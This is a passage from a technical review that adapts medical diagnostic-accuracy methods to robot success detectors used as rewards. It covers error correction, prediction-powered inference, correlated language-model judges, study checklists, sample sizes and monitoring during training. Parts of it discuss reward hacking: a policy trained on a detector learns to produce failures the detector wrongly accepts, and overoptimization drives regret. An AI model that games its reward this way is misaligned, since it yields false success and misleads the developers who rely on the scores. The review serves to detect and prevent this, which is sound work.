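| Rogan–Gladen, error rates measured on each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

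The shared correction made an already wrong result much worse, and its intervals are far from zero. The judges were far better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma 3's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, and Gemma 4 31B had 0.53 and 0.18. Most of the difference was in sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but 75% of Gemma 3's.

When two models share one set of error rates, the term subtracted in the Rogan–Gladen formula cancels out, and the corrected difference is the uncorrected difference divided by J. Dividing the uncorrected difference of −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38 gives about −33. The correction enlarges the gap on the assumption that imperfect judging shrank a real one, but here the gap came from the judge treating the two models differently.

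Measuring J for each model would have clearly revealed the problem with a shared correction in biology, but not in mathematics. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero under both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration safely.

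A policy before and after training is also a pair of models, and developers often have labels for only the earlier one. Fiedler's formula for the resulting error in the later model's estimated success rate is

$$\text{error} = \frac{\pi\,\Delta\text{Se} - (1-\pi)\,\Delta\text{Sp}}{J_{\text{old}}}$$

where the differences are new minus old. For the policy at 50% true success whose detector dropped from 94% to 70% specificity, the error is 0.5 × 0.24 / 0.84, which gives the same 14 points as before.

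### Prediction-powered inference

The last row of the biology table uses a version of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which never estimates sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the verdicts are off on average and subtracts that amount. Suppose a detector accepts 60% of a policy's episodes, and a person labels a random 100 of them. If the detector accepted 60 of those 100 and 50 really succeeded, the verdicts run 10 points too high, and the estimate is 50%. In symbols,

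$$\hat\pi_{\text{PPI}} = A_{\text{unlabelled}} - \left(A_{\text{labelled}} - \pi_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

This works whatever the cause of the errors, including exploitation by the policy, because the labelled episodes come from the same policy as the rest. PPI++ adds a weight $\lambda$ that controls how much the verdicts count:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{PPI++}} = \pi_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(A_{\text{unlabelled}} - A_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

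When the weight $\lambda$ is 1, the estimator is ordinary prediction-powered inference (PPI). If the detector is useless, the best $\lambda$ is zero and the estimate uses only the labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples of the same kind of episode, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen. The table uses their formulas and the variance above to give the standard error, in percentage points, for the two versions of the detector that accepts 60% of episodes. It assumes 100 labelled and 900 unlabelled episodes from the same policy.

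| Method | Specificity 94%, true success 64% | Specificity 70%, true success 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 100 labels | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| PPI | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| PPI++, best weight | 3.0 | 4.1 |

With the weaker detector, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the detector's verdicts and using the labels alone. PPI++ saves only about a third of the labels, since 100 labels with the detector give about the same precision as 150 without it. With the better detector, 100 labels and PPI++ give about the same precision as 250 labels alone.

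PPI needs fresh labels for every model. If the labelled episodes come from a policy with a different success rate, the average error of the verdicts changes and the estimate is biased. Fiedler shows that if PPI++ labels are reused across models and the weight is chosen to remove this bias, PPI++ reduces to the Rogan–Gladen formula. Even with fresh labels, PPI++ overstated the lead in biology, though it found the right winner under both judges. With twice as many labels, both intervals lay entirely above the true lead of 4.8 points.

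### Testing without any reference standard

Sometimes nobody can establish the truth, and researchers try to infer it from how several imperfect tests agree. Hui and Walter showed how this can work with two tests and two populations, as *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains. If each test errs independently once the true status is fixed, the probability that both are positive in population $i$ is

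$$P_i(+,+) = \text{Se}_1\text{Se}_2\,\pi_i + (1-\text{Sp}_1)(1-\text{Sp}_2)(1-\pi_i)$$

and similar equations hold for the other three combinations of results. The four probabilities add up to one, so each population supplies three independent facts. Two populations supply six, which is enough to solve for the six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. With three tests, one population is enough, by a rule that *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* attributes to Hui and Walter.

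Dawid and Skene developed a related method in 1979 for groups of people rating the same cases. It starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority opinion, and uses these answers to estimate each rater's error rates. It then updates the answers, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. Researchers call both approaches latent class models because the true class of each case is hidden.

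Hui and Walter's method requires two populations that differ in prevalence, with each test keeping the same sensitivity and specificity in both. A developer could apply it by running two detectors on episodes from a weak policy and a strong one. But the strong policy's failures may be subtler, in which case specificity would differ too.

Independence is an even more doubtful assumption. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that medical tests often measure the same substance, or all work better on severe cases, and that ignoring this dependence biases the estimates. If two detectors made exactly the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and the model would estimate that both are perfect, however often they were wrong.

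Language models used as judges come uncomfortably close to this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 pairs that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between two judges' errors was $\bar\phi = 0.391$. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is approximately

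$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

which gives 2.18 for the nine judges. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could bring the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges.

Across Kohli's datasets, the Dawid–Skene method and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. People disagreed about many of the sentence pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of effective votes was also about two on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. Robot detectors may have the same problem, since in *FailBench* a majority vote of the three best detectors barely improved on the best one alone.

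Asking one judge repeatedly is even worse. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten verdicts per item from seven models checking answers against a reference. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A latent class model that assumed the verdicts were independent treated the judge's consistency as accuracy, and its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate missed the true value in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset.

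Adding a parameter for the correlation raised coverage to 90% on the balanced part of the benchmark, for both the false acceptance rate and the share of correct answers. The model with this parameter generally needs at least five verdicts per item, and those verdicts must sometimes differ. Most success detectors always return the same verdict for the same video, so they don't meet the second requirement.

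Ranking policies is easier than measuring their success rates. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) proved in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that a single judge can rank models correctly on a yes-or-no scale without any labels, given enough data, if its error rates are the same for every model and it does better than chance. The apparent success rate is then a constant plus J times the true one, so the order is preserved. The proof doesn't extend to scales with three or more grades. The ranking can be wrong when error rates differ between models, as in Fiedler's biology results, where both judges ranked the two models in the wrong order.

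Latent class models are most believable when the tests work in different ways, because they are then less likely to make the same mistakes. Robot tasks allow this in a way written answers don't, since different sensors can check the same outcome. A camera can't show whether a connector has latched, but a force sensor may register the click. The camera may in turn clearly show a dropped object that the force sensor can't detect. A developer who paired these two detectors would have a better case that their errors are independent than one who paired two vision-language models, though both detectors would still wrongly pass a half-latched connector that clicks and looks right.

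## Which medical study designs should a detector pass before training begins?

Accurate labels are of little use if they cover the wrong episodes or too few. Before using a detector to train a policy, a developer has to decide which episodes to test it on, how many to label, and what result would be good enough to proceed. Medical researchers have standard study designs for these decisions, and most apply to robots with some changes.

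### Four questions, in order

In *The architecture of diagnostic research*, Sackett and Haynes (2002) sort diagnostic studies by the question each can answer. Their example is a blood test for B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), a hormone the heart releases under strain. Physicians hoped the test would identify patients whose left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, was working poorly.

| Phase | Question | BNP study | Comparable detector study |
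|---|---|---|---|
| I | Do results differ between people known to have the disorder and healthy people? | A British hospital compared patients with normal volunteers and found no overlap in their results | Compare scores for successful videos with scores for the same videos under a wrong instruction |
| II | Are people with certain results more likely to have the disorder? | A Belgian hospital's results gave a cut-off that best separated severe cases from normal volunteers | Choose a score threshold on similarly clear cases |
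| III | Does the test work among patients whom a doctor would reasonably suspect of having the disorder? | Family doctors referred 126 patients with suspected heart failure | Judge every attempt by the policy that the developer is about to train |
| IV | Do tested patients end up healthier than similar untested ones? | None described | Compare policies trained with and without the detector |

The BNP test looked excellent in phases I and II. In the phase III study, ultrasound scans of the heart showed the disorder in about a third of the referred patients, and the researchers concluded that routine BNP measurement was unlikely to improve diagnosis. Sackett and Haynes still value the early phases as a quick, cheap way to rule out a hopeless test.

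Tests on constructed failures, which make up much of the *RoboReward* benchmark, belong in phase I. *FailBench* and the *RoboJev* tests come closer to phase III because they include many real attempts, but those came from other people's policies. The pre-training check in *CriticHack* is a true phase III study because it scored the initial policy's own episodes.

*RoboReward* also has a phase IV comparison. Lee and colleagues trained one robot policy on three rewards and tested each resulting policy in 20 trials per task.

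| Reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human verdicts | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

On the monkey task, training with RoboReward 8B led to 10 successes, compared with 2 for Gemini and 15 for human verdicts. RoboReward 8B's lead over Gemini is unlikely to be due to luck in the trials, but its gap with human verdicts could be. Twenty trials of a finished policy also don't show how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

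A phase IV study requires training, so a developer can't complete one beforehand. The earlier phases are useful as a gate only if their results predict how training will turn out. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a detector's accuracy on recorded episodes and the success of the policy it trained. But they compared checkpoints of a single detector, along with the model it started from, so the accuracies ranged from poor to good. The correlation is weaker evidence for choosing between two good detectors that make different mistakes.

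### The checklists and their current versions

*Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reporting checklists from risk-of-bias tools. The checklists cover whether researchers wrote down enough for a reader to understand what they did, while the tools cover whether the design could have distorted the result. Researchers can report a badly designed study in full, so a complete checklist doesn't make the result trustworthy.

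The main reporting checklist for diagnostic tests is STARD 2015, which the EQUATOR Network publishes among its health research guidelines. The checklist's 30 items require researchers to state the test's intended use, how they selected patients, whether they set the cut-off in advance, and what the people reading the test and the reference standard knew about the other's results. They must also explain their sample size, account for missing and unclear results, and give the two-by-two table with confidence intervals.

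*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extended the STARD checklist to AI. According to Kachmar and colleagues, the additions cover where the data came from, how the researchers split it, which version of the model they ran and under what conditions, and how they turned its output into a decision.

Reviewers have mostly assessed risk of bias with QUADAS-2, a tool from 2011. They rate a study in four domains: patient selection, the index test (the test under study), the reference standard, and flow and timing (patients who dropped out and delays between the two tests). In the first three domains, they also rate applicability, which is how well the patients, the test and the reference standard match the reader's question.

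*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) has replaced QUADAS-2. Reviewers now begin by describing the ideal trial for their question, and they rate each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving one rating to a whole study. The new version also replaces the flow and timing domain with one for analysis. QUADAS-AI, a version specifically for AI, has been in preparation since 2021, but Kachmar and colleagues found no final version at the end of September 2026.

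*Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma* (2026), an early review to use QUADAS-3, covers a tissue stain for a cancer mutation. The reviewers rated 20 of 28 accuracy estimates at high risk of bias because of how the original studies selected participants. Other recurring problems were choosing thresholds after seeing the results and excluding unclear results. Developers of success detectors can make all of these mistakes.

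### A protocol for one detector and one policy

In an ideal trial of a detector, evaluators would run the policy under training conditions, record every attempt, apply the finished detector once, and have someone inspect each outcome without seeing the detector's verdict. The following steps approximate this trial.

| Step | Does the medical rule transfer? |
|---|---|
| State the intended use and the tolerable error rates | Needs altering, because the statement has to name the policy as well as the task |
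| Fix the threshold in advance | Unchanged, though a detector has more settings to fix |
| Record the policy's version and exploration settings | No medical counterpart |
| Take consecutive episodes from the policy that will train on the detector | Needs altering, because the developer produces the episodes |
| Label them without sight of the verdict | Unchanged |
| Count unclear episodes | Needs altering, because the label is usually the unclear part |
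| Report a two-by-two table for each type of failure | Needs altering, because STARD requires the mix of cases but not the accuracy for each kind |

Some medical items don't apply to success detectors. Under STARD, researchers report any harm from the tests, but judging a video harms nobody. The delay between the index test and the reference standard matters in medicine because a disease can progress in the meantime, but a recording stays the same.

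A statement of intended use should include a minimum accuracy requirement. Suppose a developer expects the policy to succeed in 10% of its early attempts and wants at least 80% of rewards to go to real successes. The odds of success are 1 to 9 before the detector's verdict and must be at least 4 to 1 after a positive one, so the positive likelihood ratio must be at least 36. If sensitivity is 90%, the detector can accept at most 2.5% of failures, which means its specificity must be at least 97.5%. Setting this limit before testing the detector makes it harder to justify a lower specificity, such as 94%, afterwards.

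Sackett and Haynes explain that researchers who choose the best cut-off for one group of patients usually get worse results on the next group. A developer should therefore choose the threshold on separate episodes and then leave it unchanged. The same applies to the choice of camera frames and, for a prompted model, the wording of the instruction. Companies can change the models they host online, so Kachmar and colleagues recommend recording the model's exact identifier, the date of access, the prompts, the settings and any repeat runs.

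Taking consecutive episodes means keeping every attempt between start and end points the developer chose in advance, including those that timed out or ended in an emergency stop. Unlike a hospital, which has to wait for patients, a developer chooses the objects' starting positions and the lighting, and should draw both from the same range that training will use. Many learning algorithms add random variation to the policy's movements so that it tries new things. That variation should stay on during the test, because it produces some of the failures the detector will have to judge.

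Episodes that a detector has already filtered are unsuitable for testing it. Sackett and Haynes illustrate the problem with data on more than 2,000 patients with suspected appendicitis, seen either in primary care or on hospital surgical wards. Family doctors tended to refer patients who had tenderness in the lower right abdomen, whether or not they had appendicitis, so most of the patients without appendicitis who reached the hospital had the tenderness too. The sign's specificity was 89% in primary care and 16% in hospital. Its positive likelihood ratio fell from 8 to 1, so finding the tenderness no longer helped surgeons diagnose appendicitis. The published percentages imply that sensitivity was just over 80% in both places. A developer who tested a detector on data it had helped to select would get a similarly misleading specificity.

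Labellers should work without seeing the detector's score or one another's answers. If two people label some of the same episodes, the developer can report how often they agree. If the outcome depends on something the camera can't show, someone has to inspect it before the robot resets the scene. In medical studies, the person reading the test should not know the diagnosis either. A frozen detector meets that condition unless the test episodes, or close copies of them, were in its training data.

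Pavlou and colleagues recommend a three-by-two table with a separate row for unclear test results. A conservative calculation counts each unclear result as an error, whether or not the patient had the disease. A developer can do the same when a detector times out or returns an unusable answer. More often, the detector gives a verdict but the labellers can't tell whether the episode succeeded. The developer can then calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 10 of 200 clear failures, for a specificity of 95%. It also accepts 15 of another 30 episodes that nobody could label. In the worst case, the 15 accepted episodes were all failures and the 15 rejected ones were all successes, which would lower specificity to 88%.

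The developer should define the types of failure before seeing any of the detector's verdicts, because types defined afterwards tend to follow the detector's mistakes. For most tasks, a reasonable starting list is wrong object, near-miss, dropped object and no real attempt. Each type gets its own table, which compares those failures with the same set of successes, so the detector has one sensitivity overall and a separate specificity for each type.

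### How many episodes are enough?

To estimate a specificity to within a margin $d$ with 95% confidence, a developer needs approximately

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{d^2}$$

labelled failures. For a specificity of 95% and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is 203. The formula for sensitivity is the same but counts successes. The number of episodes to record then depends on how often the policy produces the relevant kind. The table uses the invented policy from the worked example on reweighting, with 20% successes, 70% obvious failures and 10% near-misses.

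| Quantity | Expected value | Margin | Labels needed | Episodes to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 95% | 3 points | 203 failures | 254 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 5 points | 139 successes | 695 |
| Specificity for near-misses | 60% | 10 points | 93 near-misses | 930 |

Even a loose estimate for near-misses requires more recording than the other two. A developer who can't record 930 episodes could stage extra near-misses, but should report them separately.

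A detector that accepts none of 300 failures in a test may still have a false positive rate of about 1%. If it wrongly accepts a share $q$ of failures, the chance that it makes no mistakes on 300 independent ones is $(1-q)^{300}$, which is still 5% when $q$ is 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives a quick estimate of the highest rate the test can't rule out. With a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, just over half the rewards would go to failures if the policy succeeded in 1% of attempts. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures without a mistake.

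Testing whether a detector meets a limit takes more labels than estimating its specificity. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that the detector accepts fewer than 2.5% of failures, the limit from the intended-use calculation. The last column shows how often a good detector, with a true specificity of 99%, would pass.

| Labelled failures | False acceptances allowed | Chance that the good detector passes |
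|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 40% |
| 400 | 4 | 63% |
| 800 | 12 | 94% |

With 200 failures, the developer would reject a suitable detector more than half the time. Labelling 800 is a lot of work for one task, but much less than labelling every episode of a training run like those in *CriticHack*.

### Why related episodes count for less

These calculations assume that each episode is independent of the others. Episodes from one scene share the lighting, the camera position and the objects, so a detector that makes a mistake on one is more likely to make it on the next. If each scene supplies $m$ failures and the errors on two failures from the same scene have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ failures are worth only

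$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The same formula reduced nine language-model judges to about two votes.

Suppose the within-scene correlation $\rho$ is 0.2 and the developer has 200 failures, 20 from each of ten scenes. These are equivalent to 42 independent failures, so the margin of error around a 95% specificity is 6.6 percentage points instead of 3. If the 200 failures came from 40 scenes, five from each, they would be equivalent to 111 independent failures, and the margin would be 4 points. Adding episodes from the original ten scenes would help very little, because the equivalent number of independent failures could not exceed 50.

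Which similarities matter depends on what the developer wants to claim. A developer who will train one policy in one fixed workspace doesn't need recordings from several workspaces, although spreading the recording over several days would help in case a camera moves or the light changes. A developer who wants to claim that a detector works for new policies needs episodes from many policies, because thousands of episodes from three policies are still a sample of only three.

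### Comparing two detectors

*QUADAS-C* extends QUADAS-2 to studies that compare tests. Reviewers use it to check whether every patient had all the tests or researchers assigned the tests at random. Giving every patient every test can be expensive or unpleasant, but any number of detectors can be run on the same recordings.

Testing both detectors on the same episodes also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose detector A wrongly accepts 10 of 200 failures and detector B wrongly accepts 20. If each detector had judged its own set of 200, the 95% interval for the 5-point difference would run from just below zero to 10 points. On a shared set, the developer can use McNemar's test, which considers only the failures that exactly one detector accepted. If both detectors accepted eight of the same failures, A alone accepted two and B alone accepted twelve. If the detectors were equally good,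 a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. Had they shared no mistakes, the split would be 10 to 20, and one at least that uneven would occur about 10% of the time by chance. Pairing therefore helps most when the detectors tend to make mistakes on the same episodes.

Chen used a different paired method, the bootstrap, for *RoboJev*. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the test episodes, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between two models on that sample. On the SO-101 episodes, *RoboJev*'s 7.1-point lead over its starting model had a 95% interval of 3.0 to 11.5 points. Its 1.9-point lead over GPT-6 Astra had an interval of −1.6 to 5.2, so Astra could be as good or better, even though it saw fewer images.

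### RoboJev under QUADAS-2

Chen's evaluation is a good one to appraise because Chen is unusually open about its limits. Its three test sets are rated separately below, as they would be under QUADAS-3.

| Risk of bias | SO-101 robot, 268 episodes | Unseen laboratories, 459 episodes | Public videos, 135 of 200 scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | Low | Unclear | Unclear |
| Index test | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
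| Reference standard | Unclear | Unclear | High |
| Flow and timing | Low | Low | High |

Patient selection is a strength of the SO-101 test. Its successes and failures come from the same policies attempting the same tasks, so it avoids the case-control design that inflates medical results. Applicability is a bigger concern, because the set mixes seven policies and 41% of the episodes are successes. A developer with one weak policy would have far fewer successes and probably a different mix of failures. In the laboratory set, one of the eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera supplied 218 of the 459 episodes. If errors within a combination had a correlation of only 0.05, the 459 episodes would provide as much information as at most about 65 independent ones. Chen notes that the published intervals ignore this correlation.

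For the index test, Chen kept the threshold at 0.5 and used separate validation data to adjust the probabilities. But Chen also inspected the test sets while developing the released models, and acknowledges that this kept the evaluation from being a fully blind, one-time test. Medical blinding is meant to stop the diagnosis from influencing the person who reads a scan. With a detector, the test results can influence the developer, who may keep whichever version happens to do well on the test episodes.

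The reference standard is weakest for the public videos. Only one person labelled them, so agreement between labellers can't be measured. Chen doesn't say whether the labeller had seen any model's verdicts. The labeller also worked only from the video, as the detector did.

Chen left 65 ambiguous public videos out of the scores, which is a flow and timing concern. Chen kept them in the released data and warns against applying the reported accuracy to all public videos, but a table with a column for unclear outcomes would also show how often *RoboJev* confidently accepted the ambiguous ones.

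STARD is more useful than QUADAS-2 for spotting what a paper leaves out. Chen's results tables give balanced accuracy but not sensitivity and specificity. With 111 successes and 157 failures, *RoboJev*'s 95.2% could mean that it accepted every success and 15 failures, or that it missed ten successes and accepted one failure. If a policy succeeded in 10% of attempts, about 54% of its rewards would be correct in the first case and 94% in the second. Readers could calculate sensitivity and specificity from the predictions that Chen released for each episode. Chen has also built software for using *RoboJev* as a reward but has not yet trained a policy with it, so there is no phase IV evidence.

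### Six metrics from robotics

In robotics, a survey of verifiers by Wan and colleagues proposes a similar list, with six metrics for a score used to select recordings or rank policies.

| Proposed metric | Closest medical requirement | In Chen's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of independent episodes in each condition | Sample size | Gives episode counts, but many episodes are related |
| False positives and false negatives separately, with the number of labels behind each | Two-by-two table | Gives label counts but only a combined accuracy |
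| Source of the episodes: a person steering, a script or the policy itself | Patient selection | Describes each source |
| Agreement with human labels, and between two labellers | Comparison with a reference standard | Gives agreement with labels, but not between labellers |
| Calibration: the gap between scores and actual success rates | None in QUADAS-2 | Measures it on all three sets |
| Change in error on a new type of robot | Applicability, and replication elsewhere | Tests new laboratories, which differ in more than the robot |

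Wan and colleagues want studies to report where their episodes came from, because the source can change a detector's accuracy. They cite *GE-Sim 2.0*, which tested one detector on generated video and on real recordings of the same tasks. *GE-Sim 2.0* found an eight-point difference in accuracy and attributes it to flaws in the generated video.

The medical standards add rules about how to conduct the study. A developer could report all six metrics without fixing the threshold beforehand, keeping every consecutive episode, hiding the detector's verdicts from the labellers or accounting for unclear outcomes. The test set could even consist of carefully chosen easy episodes. Reporting false positives and false negatives separately also doesn't show how the detector performs on each type of failure. *Robometer* showed how an average over all failures can hide one type that the detector almost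 never recognises.

Calibration is the most useful item that the survey's list adds to QUADAS-2. Chen sorted *RoboJev*'s scores into ten bands and compared the average score in each with the share of episodes that really succeeded. The typical gap was 3.2 percentage points on the SO-101 episodes and 14.8 on episodes from unseen laboratories. A gap as large as the second matters when the score serves as the reward, because the policy is then rewarded too much or too little even if most verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 are right. Medical researchers check calibration when they evaluate models that predict a patient's risk, but a study of a yes-or-no test can satisfy QUADAS-2 without checking it.

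Neither list requires a second study after the policy has changed. A medical test usually doesn't change the next patient's disease, so one good phase III study can serve for years in similar clinics. A policy does change as it optimises against a detector's scores, so Wan and colleagues set out separate metrics for scores used this way, including the detector's error on episodes from both the start and the end of training.

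## How should a detector be checked while a policy trains on it?

Testing a detector on the initial policy's episodes shows how accurate it is at the start of training, but not whether its error rates will last or whether training on the detector will produce a good policy. Similarly, a medical test's accuracy doesn't show whether using the test benefits patients, so medical researchers also run trials that measure patients' health.

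### Trials that measure health

An accurate test helps a patient only if the result leads to treatment that works. *Defining the clinical pathway in Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives the example of a test with 99% accuracy for a disease that has no effective treatment. In a test-treatment trial, researchers randomly assign people to one of two testing strategies, doctors act on the results, and the researchers later compare the two groups' health. *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias* explains that such a trial compares whole pathways of testing and treatment. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided* cites an analysis of many randomized diagnostic trials in which accuracy was a poor guide to a test's clinical usefulness. Even a test's effect on doctors' decisions did not correlate with its effect on patients.

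A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows what these trials add. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening failed to find them. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's paper.

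| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval: 35% fewer to 18% more). Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening would lead to no more than 20% more interval cancers, and the result narrowly met that limit.

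Sensitivity makes the AI group's results look better than the interval cancer rate does. It is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% in the AI group. If the AI group had found the same extra cancers but still had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the rise in sensitivity would have occurred without any drop in interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms, so finding them would not necessarily help anyone. The expert panel thinks most of them did matter, because they were small but invasive.

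### Training matched policies

The counterpart for a detector is to train copies of one initial policy, some on the detector's verdicts and some on the reference standard, and compare what the trained policies do. The learning algorithm, number of episodes and starting conditions should be the same for both groups. *CriticHack* used this design when it included the simulator's own measurement as a control reward. In work on language models, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call full training followed by a test of the resulting model the gold standard, but consider it prohibitively expensive. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer.)

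The developer should compare the rates of true success and of each type of failure, because success can rise while one type of failure becomes more common. As in the Swedish trial, the developer should also decide beforehand how much worse the detector may be. One possible limit is that policies trained on it have a success rate at most 5 percentage points lower than the others, and a rate of each type of failure at most 5 points higher.

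Each reward needs several training runs because two runs on the same reward can end differently. An exact permutation test shows how many are needed. If the choice of reward made no difference, every way of splitting the results into two equal groups would be equally likely. The strongest possible evidence of a difference is that every run on one reward beats every run on the other.

| Runs on each reward | Ways to divide the runs | Chance of so clean a split, in either direction |
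|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 10% |
| 4 | 70 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.8% |

With three runs on each reward, this test can't reach the usual 5% significance level, however large the effect. Luo and colleagues ran five on each and got a p-value of 0.8% for the gap in wrong-object failures, the lowest possible with that many runs.

In a simulator, obtaining the reference standard takes almost no effort. On a real robot, someone would have to label every episode of every control run, which is the work the detector was supposed to save. A developer might therefore run the comparison on a simulated version of the task, or on one task where extra instruments can measure success. Extending the result to other tasks is risky, since *Robometer* went from a harmful reward to an excellent one when two cubes changed places.

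### Why accuracy doesn't settle the matter

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper cited by Luo and colleagues, shows that a learned reward with low error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the gap in true reward between the best available policy and the one that training produces.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose that a detector is wrong about a share $\varepsilon$ of the initial policy's episodes, and that training can make any episode at most $C$ times as likely as it was. Wrong verdicts then make up at most $C\varepsilon$ of any new policy's episodes, so the policy's average reward is within $C\varepsilon$ of its true success rate. The policy with the highest reward may look better than it is by that amount, while the truly best policy may look worse by the same amount. Therefore

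$$\text{regret} \le 2C\varepsilon$$

With an error of 1%, the regret is at most 10 percentage points if $C$ is 5, but the formula guarantees nothing if $C$ is 100. Suppose the detector always accepts one kind of failure, which makes up 0.5% of the initial episodes, and judges everything else correctly. It is right on 99.5% of those episodes, but a policy that always failed in this way would earn the full reward.

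$C$ can easily become large because small changes multiply over an episode. If training makes each of 150 chosen movements 5% more likely, the whole sequence becomes about 1,500 times as likely.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured how well test scores predict this kind of trouble. They studied 14 reward models that score answers to mathematics problems. For each of 500 problems, a language model wrote 1,024 answers, and each reward model picked its favourite. Choosing from more answers optimizes harder against the reward model. Kim and colleagues fitted one curve, $f$, to the true quality of the chosen answers and another, $g$, to the reward model's scores for them, and defined the degree of overoptimization as

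$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $x$ is the amount of optimization and $k$ its largest value. A $\gamma$ of zero means that the scores track the truth throughout. Measuring it for a single reward model took more than 500,000 model runs, so they looked for a cheaper test that would predict it. They tried 16 designs, each of which checks whether a reward model scores right answers above wrong ones. The last column shows how much of the variation in $\gamma$ between reward models the test scores explained, for five of the designs.

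| Right answers | Wrong answers | Variation explained ($r^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a GPT-4 model without RLHF | 0.03 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a GPT-4 model without RLHF | 0.18 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

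The first design, which the popular benchmark RewardBench uses for mathematics, was almost useless. Its right and wrong answers came from different sources and looked different. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (word fragments), while the same solutions with every step written out averaged 407, so a reward model could do well by recognising the style. Medical studies that compare very sick patients with healthy volunteers have much the same flaw. Using varied wrong answers made the test far more informative, which supports testing a success detector on many kinds of natural failure.

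A test that predicts overoptimization well may predict the trained policy's performance less well. One design had an $r^2$ close to 0.9 for overoptimization ($\gamma$) but only 0.74 for performance after reinforcement learning, where another design exceeded 0.83. With 14 reward models and one subject, differences of this size are uncertain. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and reward models of similar accuracy led to different policies. A good accuracy test can therefore screen out poor detectors, but developers still need to monitor training.

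### Labelling at checkpoints

The direct way to follow a detector's error rates is to keep labelling a small share of the policy's episodes.

1. Before training, choose when to check, how many episodes to label, and which results will stop the run.
2. At each check, take a block of recent episodes and record the share that the detector accepted.
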